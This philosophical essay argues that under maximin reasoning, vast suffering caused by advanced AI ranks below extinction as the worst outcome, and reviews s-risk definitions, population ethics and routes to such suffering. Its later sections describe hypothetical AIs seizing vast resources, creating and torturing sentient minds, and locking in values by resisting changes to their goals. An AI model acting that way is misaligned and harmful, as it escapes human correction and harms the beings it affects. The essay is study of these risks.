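# Vast suffering, not extinction, as the worst outcome of advanced AI in maximin reasoning

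## Maximin, suffering risks and the argument that joins them

Maximin is a rule for making decisions when the outcome is uncertain. Someone who follows it takes the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Economists and political philosophers have discussed the rule for decades, and it now comes up in debates about artificial intelligence. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) observes that officials could use maximin to defend strong precautions against AI, since the harms may be catastrophic and nobody may know enough to put probabilities on the worst of them. Sunstein includes human extinction among the catastrophes people fear.

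Extinction is the usual candidate for the worst case, but some researchers think advanced AI could cause something worse, suffering on a scale the Earth has never seen. If they are right, and if maximin is the right rule to use, then there would seem to be grounds for putting the reduction of such risks ahead of both preventing extinction and helping people in poverty.

### The rule

Suppose a farmer has to choose a crop before knowing the season's weather. The numbers are profits in thousands of dollars.

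| Action | Wet year | Normal year | Dry year | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant rice | 90 | 50 | −40 | −40 |
| Plant maize | 30 | 60 | −10 | −10 |
| Plant millet | 5 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

The rows are the farmer's possible actions, the columns are states of the world that the farmer cannot control, and each cell gives the value of one action in one state. The last column gives each action's security level, which is the value of its worst possible outcome. Under maximin the farmer plants millet, because 5 is the highest of the three security levels. In symbols, if v(a, s) is the value of action a in state s, the security level of a is the minimum of v(a, s) over all states s, and maximin selects the action for which that minimum is greatest. The name comes from *maximum minimorum*, the greatest of the least.

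Maximin does not use probabilities. A farmer who thought the three kinds of year equally likely could calculate each crop's expected value by averaging its three profits. Rice would come out at about 33, maize at about 27 and millet at 10, so maximising expected value favours the crop that maximin ranks last. Maximin also ignores the sizes of the profits and uses only their order. If rice in a wet year paid nine million dollars instead of ninety thousand, a farmer following maximin would still plant millet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out that a chooser can apply the rule knowing only which outcomes are better and which are worse.

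In political philosophy, "maximin" often also means a rule for distributing goods among people, under which inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit whoever is worst off. In the argument about suffering, the word has only the sense it has in the farmer's problem, where one chooser faces several ways the world might go.

### The outcomes and the three uses of resources

The standard account of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential to develop in desirable ways. Extinction is one of four classes of existential risk. Another is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, Bostrom's term for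 close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. In the other two, humanity reaches maturity in an irremediably flawed form, or reaches it with good prospects that later events permanently ruin. An existential catastrophe can therefore leave a great many beings alive.

"Extinction" also needs a careful definition. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, not the biological species, so descendants who had changed themselves past recognition would still count. If an AI system killed every human being and then built its own civilisation, that might count as flawed realisation under his definition, though most people would call it extinction. Greaves works through a similar difficulty in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. She considers replacing "human species" with "intelligent and sentient life on Earth", but then finds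 "on Earth" wrong as well, because people who had moved to comparably good settlements on other planets would not have suffered an existential catastrophe.

In the plain sense, extinction is the end of the human species. An empty world is a future with no sentient beings, meaning beings capable of experiences such as pleasure and pain. Human extinction would not necessarily leave an empty world, because wild animals could outlive us, and so could AI systems, some of which might be sentient.

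The literature on suffering risks, or s-risks, grew partly out of dissatisfaction with Bostrom's category of existential risk. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), objected that it groups events that lead to vast suffering with events that merely end humanity or stunt it. They defined suffering risks as risks of events that bring about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to the future suffering that people now expect and could do something about. Max Daniel, in a talk published as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), used past suffering as a fixed comparison instead. His definition requires severe suffering that is cosmic in extent, in an amount "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) concentrates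 on suffering risks that are both realistic and avoidable. Rozas, in *Review of the book*, reports that Baumann defines a suffering risk as the risk of a future with astronomical amounts of total suffering, on an unprecedented scale.

These definitions mostly cover the same futures, but the 2016 wording depends on how much suffering someone already expects. A person who expected an enormous amount would need a still larger event before calling it a suffering risk. Daniel's definition compares suffering with the past instead, so it does not vary with anyone's expectations, and it is more convenient here. A suffering risk is therefore a risk of severe suffering on a scale far beyond all suffering on Earth so far, and "vast suffering" refers to that outcome.

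Daniel explained suffering risks by extending Bostrom's classification of risks. Bostrom sorted risks by scope, from one person up to all future generations, and by severity, from barely noticeable up to "crushing", which covers death and permanent, drastic damage to the quality of life. A fatal car crash is personal in scope and crushing in severity. Daniel argued that both scales go further, with suffering risks at the far end of each. Lifelong torture with no chance of escape is arguably worse than a fatal crash, and Daniel said people commonly think it would be better not to bring into existence a life like that of a chicken in a battery cage. In scope, a catastrophe could reach beyond the future generations of one planet to sentient life throughout the universe.

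Daniel introduced suffering risks as a subclass of existential risks, then qualified the claim, because an event can cause vast suffering without being an existential catastrophe. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. With ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one, humanity may have realised nearly all of its potential, so this is hardly an existential catastrophe. Yet it involves vastly more suffering than the Earth has ever held. This is a mixed future, one with both vast suffering and vast happiness. Maximin ranks outcomes by their overall value, so whether a mixed future belongs anywhere near the bottom depends on how much happiness can make up for suffering, if it can at all. Everyone would count a future of vast suffering with little good to offset it as bad overall.

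The argument compares three uses of money and effort. Suffering-risk reduction aims to make vast suffering less likely or less extensive, for instance through research on preventing the worst failures of AI systems. Extinction prevention aims to keep humanity in existence, for instance by guarding against a deadly pandemic. Aid helps people now living in poverty. It is included because many donors would otherwise choose it and because its effects are comparatively easy to see. In *How to think about an uncertain future*, the pseudonymous essayist weeatquince (2020) would rather give to the Against Malaria Foundation than to technical research on AI safety, believing there is plenty of evidence that about £3,000 could save the life of a child in the developing world.

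### Bostrom's case against maximin, and a reply

Bostrom discussed maximin while defending a different rule. Bostrom calculated that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length could still be lived on it. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would then have an expected value at least a hundred times that of a million lives. From such figures Bostrom drew a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", one without existential catastrophe. Because maxipok could be mistaken for a version of maximin, Bostrom distinguished the two in a short paragraph.

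Nobody can remove existential risk completely. Bostrom's example is a vacuum phase transition, a change in the physical state of empty space that might have started in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could destroy us at any moment. Extinction is therefore a possible outcome of every action. Maximin compares actions only by their worst outcomes, so if extinction is always the worst, a follower of maximin must choose whichever action is best on the assumption that extinction is about to happen. On that assumption, pleasure tonight has some value, but work that would take centuries to bring benefits has none. So maximin implies, Bostrom wrote, that we should all "start partying as if there were no tomorrow". He called this implication tempting but implausible, and took it to show how much maximin differs from maxipok.

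Partying here represents anything with an immediate benefit. Among the three uses of resources, the closest equivalent is probably aid, since a malaria net given today does some good even if the world ends next year. In the table below, the first two columns of invented numbers illustrate Bostrom's reasoning, and the third represents a possibility that his paragraph leaves out.

| Action | Extinction comes soon whatever anyone does | Extinction comes soon unless people work to prevent it | AI causes vast suffering, in an amount that earlier work could reduce |
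|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | −90 | −90 | −9,990 |
| Extinction prevention | −100 | 1,000 | −10,000 |
| Suffering-risk reduction | −100 | −100 | −8,000 |

Without the third column, the security levels are −90 for aid and −100 for each of the others. A chooser following maximin therefore picks aid for a ten-point advantage and gives up the chance of a long and good future worth 1,000, which is the kind of result Bostrom objects to.

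Bostrom's argument depends on an assumption he did not defend in the passage, that nothing worse than extinction can happen. A commenter called MichaelStJules questioned this assumption on 6 September 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can with limited resources. The comment replied to an essay weeatquince had posted the day before, which recommended planning for robustness under uncertainty by choosing options that turn out well across a broad range of possible futures. MichaelStJules thought this sounded like maxipok, and added that maximin, or a policy of minimising the risk of very horrible outcomes, might instead lead us to prioritise the risks of "(badly) net negative futures", contrary to Bostrom's claim about partying.

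A future is "net negative" if the bad in it outweighs the good. MichaelStJules described these risks as a subclass of suffering risks. This fits the point about mixed futures, since a future can contain vast suffering and still be good on balance in some people's view. The comment also added the condition that the people doing the work expect to do more good than bad.

Once the table's third column is included, the lowest number in every row is the one for vast suffering, and the security levels become −9,990, −10,000 and −8,000. Aid still does its ten points of good, but suffering-risk reduction has by far the best worst case. The figures assume a good deal, above all that the work would make the worst outcome less bad. If some possibility of vast suffering were as impossible to remove as the vacuum phase transition, the three rows might share the same lowest number, and Bostrom's difficulty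 could return in a new form. MichaelStJules wrote only a few lines in reply and did not say when a person ought to use maximin.

### When maximin is reasonable

Few defenders of maximin recommend it for every decision, and simple cases show why. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one action yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of eight units to avoid a possible loss of one. John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, discusses a series of cases in which one action yields 0 or n and the other yields 1/n or 1. When n is small, the second may be a sensible choice. When n is a million, the second guarantees a millionth of a unit and yields at most one, while the first might yield a million. Maximin still requires the second. Rawls, whose use of the rule is the most famous in philosophy, wrote that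 it is not in general a suitable guide to choice under uncertainty.

Rawls needed a rule for one special situation. He imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place in that society they would occupy. He thought they would choose much as someone would if an enemy were going to assign their place. He borrowed three conditions from the economist William Fellner to explain why such caution makes sense there but not everywhere.

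1. The chooser has no knowledge of how likely the various outcomes are, or only extremely insecure knowledge. Rawls granted that the natural way to choose is to multiply values by probabilities and add them up, so a person who declines to do this must have some reason to distrust the probabilities. He thought the distrust especially fitting when the decision is a fundamental one that the chooser has to justify to others.
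2. The chooser cares very little, if at all, for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. It is then not worth taking a chance for the sake of something more.
3. The actions that maximin rejects have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

The first condition describes what other writers call deep uncertainty, in which people can name the possible outcomes but cannot give them reliable probabilities. Sunstein calls it Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. John Maynard Keynes made much the same distinction that year. The price of copper twenty years from now is uncertain in this sense, while a game of roulette is not, because anyone can calculate the odds.

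Rawls argued that all three conditions hold to a high degree behind the veil of ignorance. The parties have no basis for estimating their chances of ending up rich or poor. The principles he favoured would assure them a satisfactory minimum, so they have little reason to gamble for more. A rival principle, such as maximising the total or average satisfaction of desires, might in some circumstances permit serfdom, or at least grave losses of liberty, which they could not accept. Rawls held that the conditions work best in combination. Grave danger alone does not justify maximin if the chooser can estimate how likely it is, or if avoiding it means giving up something of great worth.

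In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to environmental policy to make sense of the precautionary principle, the idea that society should act against serious threats before scientists have proved that they are real. Sunstein quotes the example Gardiner uses to introduce maximin. If you choose option A, you either receive $100 or get shot. If you choose option B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B because its worst outcome, the slap, is better than being shot.

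Rawls's conditions explain why choosing B looks so sensible. You don't know the odds. The most you can lose by taking B is a hundred dollars and the sting of a slap, which matters little next to your life. And you could hardly accept the worst outcome of A. As Sunstein notes, knowing the odds could change the verdict. If A were 99.99999 per cent likely to pay out, and B just as likely to bring the slap, A might well be better.

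Gardiner added a fourth condition, that the outcomes considered must be "realistic" in some appropriate sense, so that only credible threats count. Without it, anyone could control a maximin decision by inventing a catastrophe. For example, you could imagine that B's fifty-dollar note carries a curse that will torment you forever. Nothing in the table of outcomes is worse than that, so under maximin you would have to choose option A and risk the bullet. It is hard to say how much evidence makes a threat credible, and the answer matters a great deal for scenarios about AI systems that do not yet exist. Gardiner argued that when all four conditions hold, running the risk of disaster may well be foolhardy, other things being equal. He gave buying insurance as an everyday example of this reasoning.

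### The argument

In the 2017 talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel presented a much simpler argument in order to reject it: the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks; suffering risks are the worst risks; therefore the best thing to do is to prevent suffering risks. Daniel did not attribute this argument to anyone, and objected that its first premise ignores how probable a risk is, how much anyone can reduce it and how many people are already working on it. If vast suffering had no chance of happening, or if nobody could do anything about it, trying to prevent it would be pointless, however terrible it would be.

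Rawls's and Gardiner's conditions allow a more careful version. They supply a reason for setting probabilities aside, which is that nobody has reliable ones, and they keep out the merely imaginable by demanding realism. Together with the suggestion in MichaelStJules's comment, they yield an argument with five premises:

1. A person should choose by maximin when four conditions hold: the probabilities are unknown or very insecure, gains above the guaranteed minimum matter little, the rejected actions have outcomes one can hardly accept, and the outcomes under consideration are realistic.
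2. Vast suffering is worse than extinction.
3. Advanced AI could realistically cause vast suffering, so this outcome passes the realism condition and belongs in the comparison.
4. The other three conditions hold for the choice between suffering-risk reduction, extinction prevention and aid.
5. Suffering-risk reduction improves the worst case more than extinction prevention or aid does.

Therefore, a person choosing among these three uses of resources should put suffering-risk reduction first.

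## Whether vast suffering is worse than extinction

In the invented figures used in reply to Bostrom, vast suffering was about a hundred times worse than extinction. Maximin uses only the order of outcomes, so the size of that gap does not matter, but the claim that vast suffering is worse still needs a defence. That claim is easy to defend for some futures, but for others it depends on whether happiness can make up for suffering, which philosophers disagree about.

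### A future in which nearly every life is bad

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes a future called Common-sense Infernotopia, in which the resources of the whole solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Suppose this future is on its way, and a decision-maker can gamble on a new technology that will either end civilisation painlessly before the suffering begins or produce the same hell with ten times as many beings. The paper suggests that the larger hell is about ten times as bad. In that case the gamble is worth taking whenever the chance of the larger hell is below one in ten.

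This reasoning fits what philosophers call the total view, which values a future by adding up how well each life goes for the one living it. A life scores above zero if it is worth living and below zero if it is not. An empty world scores zero because it has no lives to add up. A future with a trillion lives at −5 and a million at +50 scores 50 million minus five trillion, which is close to minus five trillion. The empty world is therefore better, and adding more miserable lives widens the difference.

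Someone can reach the same ranking without calculating a total. In *The weight of suffering*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) finds it extremely plausible that adding a life not worth living always makes an outcome worse. If that is right, each miserable life added to an empty world makes it worse, so a world containing only a trillion miserable lives must be worse than an empty one. People who disagree about how to weigh happiness against suffering can all accept this, because neither world contains any happiness.

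Average utilitarianism, which values a world by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, does conflict with Mogensen's principle. On this theory, adding a life at −5 to a history that averages −10 is an improvement, so a miserable future could be better than extinction if the past was even more miserable. Mogensen repeats Derek Parfit's objection to theories of this sort, that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children".

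### What extinction would cost

Extinction might be bad in ways that a count of future welfare leaves out. Most obviously, people would die. Simon Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, treats each of those deaths as a personal disaster, and holds that more deaths matter more. Even people who give suffering special moral weight can think death is bad for reasons other than suffering. Magnus Vinding (2020), in *Suffering and happiness*, quotes the political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld, who holds that death cuts off our projects and that killing people thwarts their deep desire to go on living.

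A violent extinction therefore belongs some way below zero. But it could not kill many more than eight billion people, whereas vast suffering by definition far exceeds the suffering of everyone who has ever died violently. An AI system that caused such suffering might well kill everyone too.

The loss that the philosopher Robert Adams had in mind is harder to quantify. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Adams proposes to base this part of ethics on a commitment to humanity's future as "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects". The project includes the search for knowledge, our artistic traditions, the hope that our grandchildren will have grandchildren of their own, and the aim of a more just, more rewarding and more peaceful society. Adams thinks we owe it some loyalty. Extinction would end the project, but so would most futures of vast suffering, since a world full of tormented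 beings would completely fail to be such a society. The project would also end if AI systems replaced humanity and then filled the world with suffering.

So loyalty to the project narrows the gap only where recognisably human life continues amid the suffering. To reverse the ranking, a person would have to think the project worth continuing however much misery it involves, even for the people who continue it. Bostrom does not go that far. Bostrom counts a small population living wretchedly in a ruined ecosystem, with great technology unused, as an existential catastrophe unless someone reverses it. Bostrom also allows that one existential catastrophe can be beneficial if it prevents a worse one.

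Knutsson also doubts that knowledge or culture is valuable in itself, apart from any good it does to anyone, and asks how much extreme suffering such value could justify. Knutsson compares accepting suffering for its sake to accepting misery and death among innocent victims for the sake of national glory. Even if the survival of human culture is worth as much as a billion happy lives, a billion lives as bad as those are good would cancel that value, and vast suffering could involve far more of them. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a reason to expect the same for any finite value. However bad an infernal future is, it seems one could always make it twice as bad by making it much bigger.

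A more basic doubt is whether a life can be compared with non-existence. A being who never exists has no welfare, not even a welfare of zero, so perhaps it makes no sense to say that non-existence would have been better for that being. But an empty world can rank above a world of vast suffering without being better for anyone, because a life of agony is bad for whoever lives it and an empty world contains no one for whom anything is bad.

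The doubt is a stronger objection to the idea that extinction is bad because happy people will never be born. Vinding quotes Michael St. Jules, the commenter who questioned Bostrom's account of maximin, as arguing that an absence of pleasure does not matter to someone who will never exist, whereas there is no suffering unless somebody experiences it. Accepting the doubt therefore lowers the value of survival without making misery any less bad. It counts against the ranking only if worlds with different inhabitants cannot be ranked at all, and then maximin cannot identify a worst outcome.

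### Mixed futures

In their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor imagined a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. Suppose each happy life is worth +1 and each unhappy life is exactly as bad as a happy life is good. If a person gives suffering w times as much weight as happiness, the value of this future is 10³⁵ − w × 10²⁵. Althaus and Gloor call a figure like w a "normative exchange rate".

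| View | Value of the mixed future | Compared with an empty world |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness offsets suffering one for one (w = 1) | About 10³⁵ | Far better |
| Suffering counts a thousand times as much (w = 1,000) | Still about 10³⁵ | Far better |
| Nothing can offset extreme suffering | Below zero, if the unhappy lives are bad enough | Worse |

As the middle row shows, someone can care a thousand times as much about suffering as about happiness and still think this future far better than none. Extinction becomes the better outcome only when w exceeds ten billion. That threshold falls to ten thousand if each unhappy life is a million times as bad as each happy life is good.

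Giving suffering extra weight makes more difference when the numbers of happy and miserable people are closer. In *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, Knutsson and Vinding (2024) mention a world with five people of positive welfare for every miserable one. If the good and bad lives are equally intense, giving suffering more than five times the weight of happiness makes that world worse than an empty one.

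#### Offsetting one for one

The case for giving suffering and happiness equal weight can start from choices people make within their own lives. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord observes that people go to the gym, or sprint for the bus to reach the theatre on time. They accept some discomfort for something they enjoy, and on all the usual theories of wellbeing such trades can improve a life. Classical utilitarians weigh suffering against happiness in the same way across different people's lives, because they count everyone's wellbeing equally.

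Mayerfeld objects to the view that happiness and suffering matter equally by comparing two drugs. The first is the anaesthetic doctors give surgery patients to spare them agony. The second is an imaginary drug, with no drawbacks, that gives people joy as intense as that agony. If happiness and suffering mattered equally, giving people the second drug would be as important as giving them the first. Mayerfeld finds it quite clear that it would be less important.

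A defender of equal weights might suspect that we cannot really imagine the joy. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that something can kill a person within minutes, but nothing that happens in a few minutes could improve a person's reproductive prospects by as much as death reduces them. That would explain why humans feel terrible pain so much more easily than rapturous joy, and it suggests that other kinds of being could have joys as intense as the worst pains. But Mayerfeld's example already assumes that the joy is as intense as the suffering. Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, also grants equal intensity, at least for the sake of argument, but denies that the two would have the same moral gravity, because preventing suffering is urgent in a way that creating new happiness is not.

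It also matters who gets the happiness. If I run for a bus to get to a play, I bear the discomfort and I get the enjoyment. In the mixed future, the beings who suffer are not the ones who are happy, so the happiness does not compensate them. The philosopher Robert Nozick similarly objected to using one person for another's benefit. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, an article on the website Utilitarianism.net, gives the utilitarian answer that every person in need is also an individual with only one life, so nobody can reasonably demand a veto over every trade-off. This is a good answer when the beneficiaries are in need, but it is less persuasive when they are already happy and would become happier, or when they do not yet exist.

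#### Giving suffering extra weight

Mayerfeld's drug example is a reason to set w above one. Ord replies that giving suffering extra weight may be meaningless. Happiness and suffering have no natural common unit, so "suffering counts ten times as much" needs a scale that measures both. If the scale measures moral importance, a unit of suffering and a unit of happiness are equally important by definition, and the extra weight disappears. If it measures contribution to a person's wellbeing, the claim makes sense, but Ord thinks its consequences are absurd.

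Suppose everyone wants to accept five units of suffering to gain ten units of happiness. They would all be better off. Yet anyone who weights suffering more than twice as heavily as happiness must judge the result worse, and a utilitarian who does so must try to prevent it. Ord adds that a similar case against a smaller weight is easy to construct.

Some of Knutsson and Vinding's reasons for giving priority to suffering do not apply to Ord's case. They care most about severe suffering that the victims do not consent to, or that the victims think nothing could make worthwhile. People who willingly accept five units of suffering for ten of happiness are in neither position. One could therefore give extra weight only to involuntary suffering, though this view would be more complicated than a single exchange rate. The suffering of the 10²⁵ unhappy beings would presumably get the extra weight,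 but that weight would have to be enormous to change the verdict on their future.

#### Suffering that nothing can offset

Knutsson and Vinding themselves go further than giving suffering extra weight. They think adding severe suffering can make an outcome bad overall even if it contains vast amounts of good. They argue that a victim who finds the torment unbearable, and judges that no good could outweigh it, has a plausible claim that the whole outcome is unacceptable. Nobody has such a complaint when happy beings fail to come into existence.

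Ord knew of no mainstream philosopher who had ever supported negative utilitarianism, the family of theories that combine utilitarianism with a priority for reducing suffering. Knutsson and Vinding, however, cite philosophers with similar views, including Ingemar Hedenius, who seems to have been most sympathetic to the idea that no goods can counterbalance some kinds of misery.

The simplest version of the idea, that happiness cannot offset any suffering, is easy to attack. It implies that one brief toothache makes a world of billions of ecstatically happy people worse than no world at all, which the philosopher Thomas Hurka called absurd. Knutsson and Vinding question how much we can learn about real priorities from such abstract choices. Another response is to set a threshold, so that happiness can offset toothaches but not torture.

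Mogensen shows that two less dramatic beliefs lead to a threshold:

1. However many good lives a world gains, it becomes worse overall if it also gains enough lives that are slightly not worth living.
2. Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are slightly not worth living.

If ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad lives, as the second belief holds, then so is one tortured life. Suppose one were no worse than a thousand slightly bad lives. Then two would be no worse than two thousand, and ten billion would be no worse than ten trillion, which contradicts the second belief. By the first belief, enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any amount of happiness, so no amount of happiness can outweigh one tortured life. If just one of the 10²⁵ unhappy beings lives such a life, the mixed future is worse than an empty world.

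The proof assumes that we can compare any two populations. Without that assumption, Mogensen derives a weaker conclusion, which requires the number of tortured lives to reach some threshold, perhaps ten billion. Althaus and Gloor's example has a million billion times that many unhappy beings, though they did not specify how unhappy these beings are.

Ord argues against the threshold by considering a long series of pains, from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each pain is only finitely worse than the one below it, then a million people in agony is only finitely worse than a million people with pinpricks, and by similar steps only finitely worse than one person with one pinprick. Some amount of happiness can make up for a pinprick, so a large enough amount can make up for the agony. To avoid this result, a believer in the threshold has to accept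 a sudden jump somewhere, for instance between two pains that a sufferer could hardly tell apart. Ord finds such a jump very unintuitive but can imagine someone accepting it.

The two arguments conflict over Mogensen's second belief. Anyone persuaded by Ord's series has reason to think that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of unrelieved agony. Many find this claim, known as the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, very hard to believe. The other way to avoid Mogensen's conclusion is to give up the first belief and hold that some lives are so good, perhaps in their autonomy or meaning, that they can justify any number of slightly bad lives alongside them.

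Mogensen does not endorse the threshold, and thinks its biggest drawback is that it seems to make extinction desirable, since somebody will almost certainly live a tortured life at some point. One could reply by setting the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever fall below it. This reply helps less here, because beings might fall below even that threshold in an outcome with vast suffering.

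A limit on how good the future can be might also give the mixed future a negative value. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers the common-sense view that a society of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people is already close to the best possible, while badness has no limit. If the limit applies to happiness alone, the 10³⁵ happy lives are worth little more than that society, and the 10²⁵ unhappy lives outweigh them. If we instead subtract suffering from happiness first and apply the limit to the result, the mixed future is about as good as a future can be.

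### The worst total or the worst life

So far, the worst outcome has meant the one with the lowest value when everyone in it is counted. It could instead mean the one that contains the worst single life. Knutsson and Vinding mention two philosophers, Richard Ryder and Joseph Mendola, who refuse to add suffering across individuals and give absolute priority to the worst-off. Ryder measures moral significance by "the degree of pain suffered by the maximum sufferers". On this reading, an empty world is still better than one with a miserable life in it, but the unhappy beings in the mixed future together count for no more than the unhappiest of them.

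On the worst-life reading of maximin, the scale of suffering doesn't matter, even though scale is what sets a suffering risk apart from other suffering. Tomasik describes "necklacing", a practice that emerged in South Africa in the 1980s, in which attackers put a petrol-soaked tyre around a victim and set it alight. On this reading, a world with one such death may be nearly as bad as a world with 10²⁵ of them. People will probably go on dying in comparable agony whatever anyone does about AI, so an ordinary future may already be close to the worst possible outcome.

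The worst future life could be worse than any life today. Knutsson notes that future beings might have a greater capacity for suffering than anyone alive now, and that torturers might have more effective methods. The agony might also last much longer than a human body could survive. If maximin compares outcomes only by their worst life, someone who follows it would fear AI for how intense or prolonged it could make one being's suffering, and would be indifferent to the number of victims. The argument for reducing suffering risks rests mostly on that number, so it needs a reading of "worst outcome" that takes the number into account.

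### Which futures fall below extinction

A future in which nearly every life is miserable is worse than extinction on almost any view. Classical utilitarians, people who think nothing can offset torture, and people who judge a future only by its worst life all agree on this. The exceptions are people who judge the world by its average welfare and think the past was even worse, and people who would continue the human project however much suffering that involved. Agreement is nearly as wide, at least among people who add up welfare, that a future with some happiness but more suffering is also worse than extinction. Its total welfare is negative even if happiness and suffering count equally, and giving suffering extra weight only lowers the total.

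The dispute is over futures with much more happiness than suffering. These are worse than extinction if nothing can offset extreme suffering, or if suffering has enough weight relative to happiness to outweigh the larger amount of happiness. The second premise doesn't depend on these futures, because it needs only one kind of future that is worse than extinction, and a uniformly miserable one is enough. The dispute would determine whether the premise holds if AI could realistically produce mixed futures but not uniformly miserable ones.

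## How advanced AI could cause vast suffering

AI might produce a uniformly miserable future or only a mixed one, depending on how the suffering comes about. People who study suffering risks have proposed four main ways AI could cause vast suffering. An AI could create suffering minds as a by-product of pursuing some other goal. It could torture minds to carry out a threat. A cruel person, or an AI that has picked up cruel aims, could gain lasting power. Or an AI could have almost the right values, but with an error that makes it more dangerous than an AI that cares about nobody.

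DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses Baumann's terms for these routes. The by-product route is "incidental", and the other three are "agential" because an agent causes the suffering on purpose. Baumann also describes "natural" suffering risks, which cover suffering that no agent causes, such as that of animals on distant planets. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* states that no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely.

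### What the four routes share

Each route to vast suffering requires minds that can suffer, the ability to create them in huge numbers, and conditions that last for a long time. It also requires that anyone who cares about the suffering is too weak to stop it.

Animals and people can already suffer, but most of the scenarios involve digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. Nobody knows whether such systems are possible. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people, including AI researchers, philosophers, professional forecasters and specialists in digital minds, conducted in February and March 2025. The median respondent thought it 90 per cent likely that digital minds are possible in principle and 73 per cent likely that someone will eventually create one, with a 20 per cent chance of this happening by 2030 and 50 per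 cent by 2050. Many respondents reasoned that experience depends on how a system works, whatever its material, while sceptics said it might require living tissue.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already think digital minds are likely or important. The AI researchers and policy experts gave a median probability of 50 per cent for digital minds by 2040, while the professional forecasters gave 15 per cent. There were only seven forecasters, so the gap may mean little. Caviola and Saad also point to a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers, in which the median respondent also gave a 50 per cent chance of AI systems with subjective experience by 2050.

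For the questions about numbers, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040. The median estimate was that digital minds would together have as much capacity to be benefited or harmed as a billion humans within five years of the first one's creation, and as much as a trillion humans within ten. In one calculation behind the fast estimates, the human brain may perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a trillion minds that each needed as much computation would require 10²⁷ operations per second. That much effective computing power may well exist by the ten-year mark. Other respondents expected far slower growth. The mean estimate for matching a trillion humans was nearly 500 years, even excluding those who answered "never".

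Even a trillion suffering minds might not amount to vast suffering if they suffered only briefly. As DiGiovanni notes, the meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals every year since 1970, and about 70 billion in 2020. Wild animals have been suffering for hundreds of millions of years. Suffering caused by AI would have to spread beyond Earth or last a very long time to far exceed this.

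DiGiovanni's risk factors include space settlement, vast computing resources in the hands of agents willing to cause suffering, and "value lock-in", where one set of values stays in control more or less permanently. AI could cause lock-in because an agent that judges every plan by its present goals will usually try to prevent anyone from changing them. Space settlement could make the suffering harder to stop, since civilisations separated by enormous distances would struggle to coordinate.

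### Suffering as a by-product

On this route nobody wants the suffering. It happens because an AI finds suffering minds useful and has no reason to care about them.

| Step | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|
| An AI, or an economy run by AI systems, gains control of vast resources | Its goals give no weight to the welfare of the minds it creates |
| It creates huge numbers of minds as workers, simulations or parts of larger programs | Such minds do the job better or more cheaply than the alternatives |
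| The minds are sentient | The useful kind of processing brings experience with it, or leaving experience out costs extra |
| Their experiences are mostly bad | Suffering helps them function, or nothing pushes their experiences in a better direction |
| The suffering continues | Redesigning the minds would cost the AI something, and nobody else can intervene |

In the 2017 talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel illustrated the route with a well-known thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might run sentient simulations to estimate its chances of meeting aliens who would interfere with production. It might also create worker programs that learn from suffering, as people learn not to touch a hot plate. DiGiovanni adds that a civilisation might simulate the evolution of other kinds of life in fine detail, and so recreate generations of animals suffering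 from hunger and predation.

Advanced AI could cause vast suffering even if it stays under human control. Slaveholders and factory farmers have caused enormous suffering mostly for the sake of cheap labour and cheap food, and people might treat digital workers the same way. Daniel worried that the first sentient AI systems might be "voiceless", unable to communicate in language, so that people could make them suffer without noticing. Most people's disapproval of cruelty offers little protection against suffering they don't see or don't think of as cruelty. Vast suffering could also occur without digital sentience. Settlers who valued untouched nature might spread wildlife to other planets, where animals would suffer as they do on Earth.

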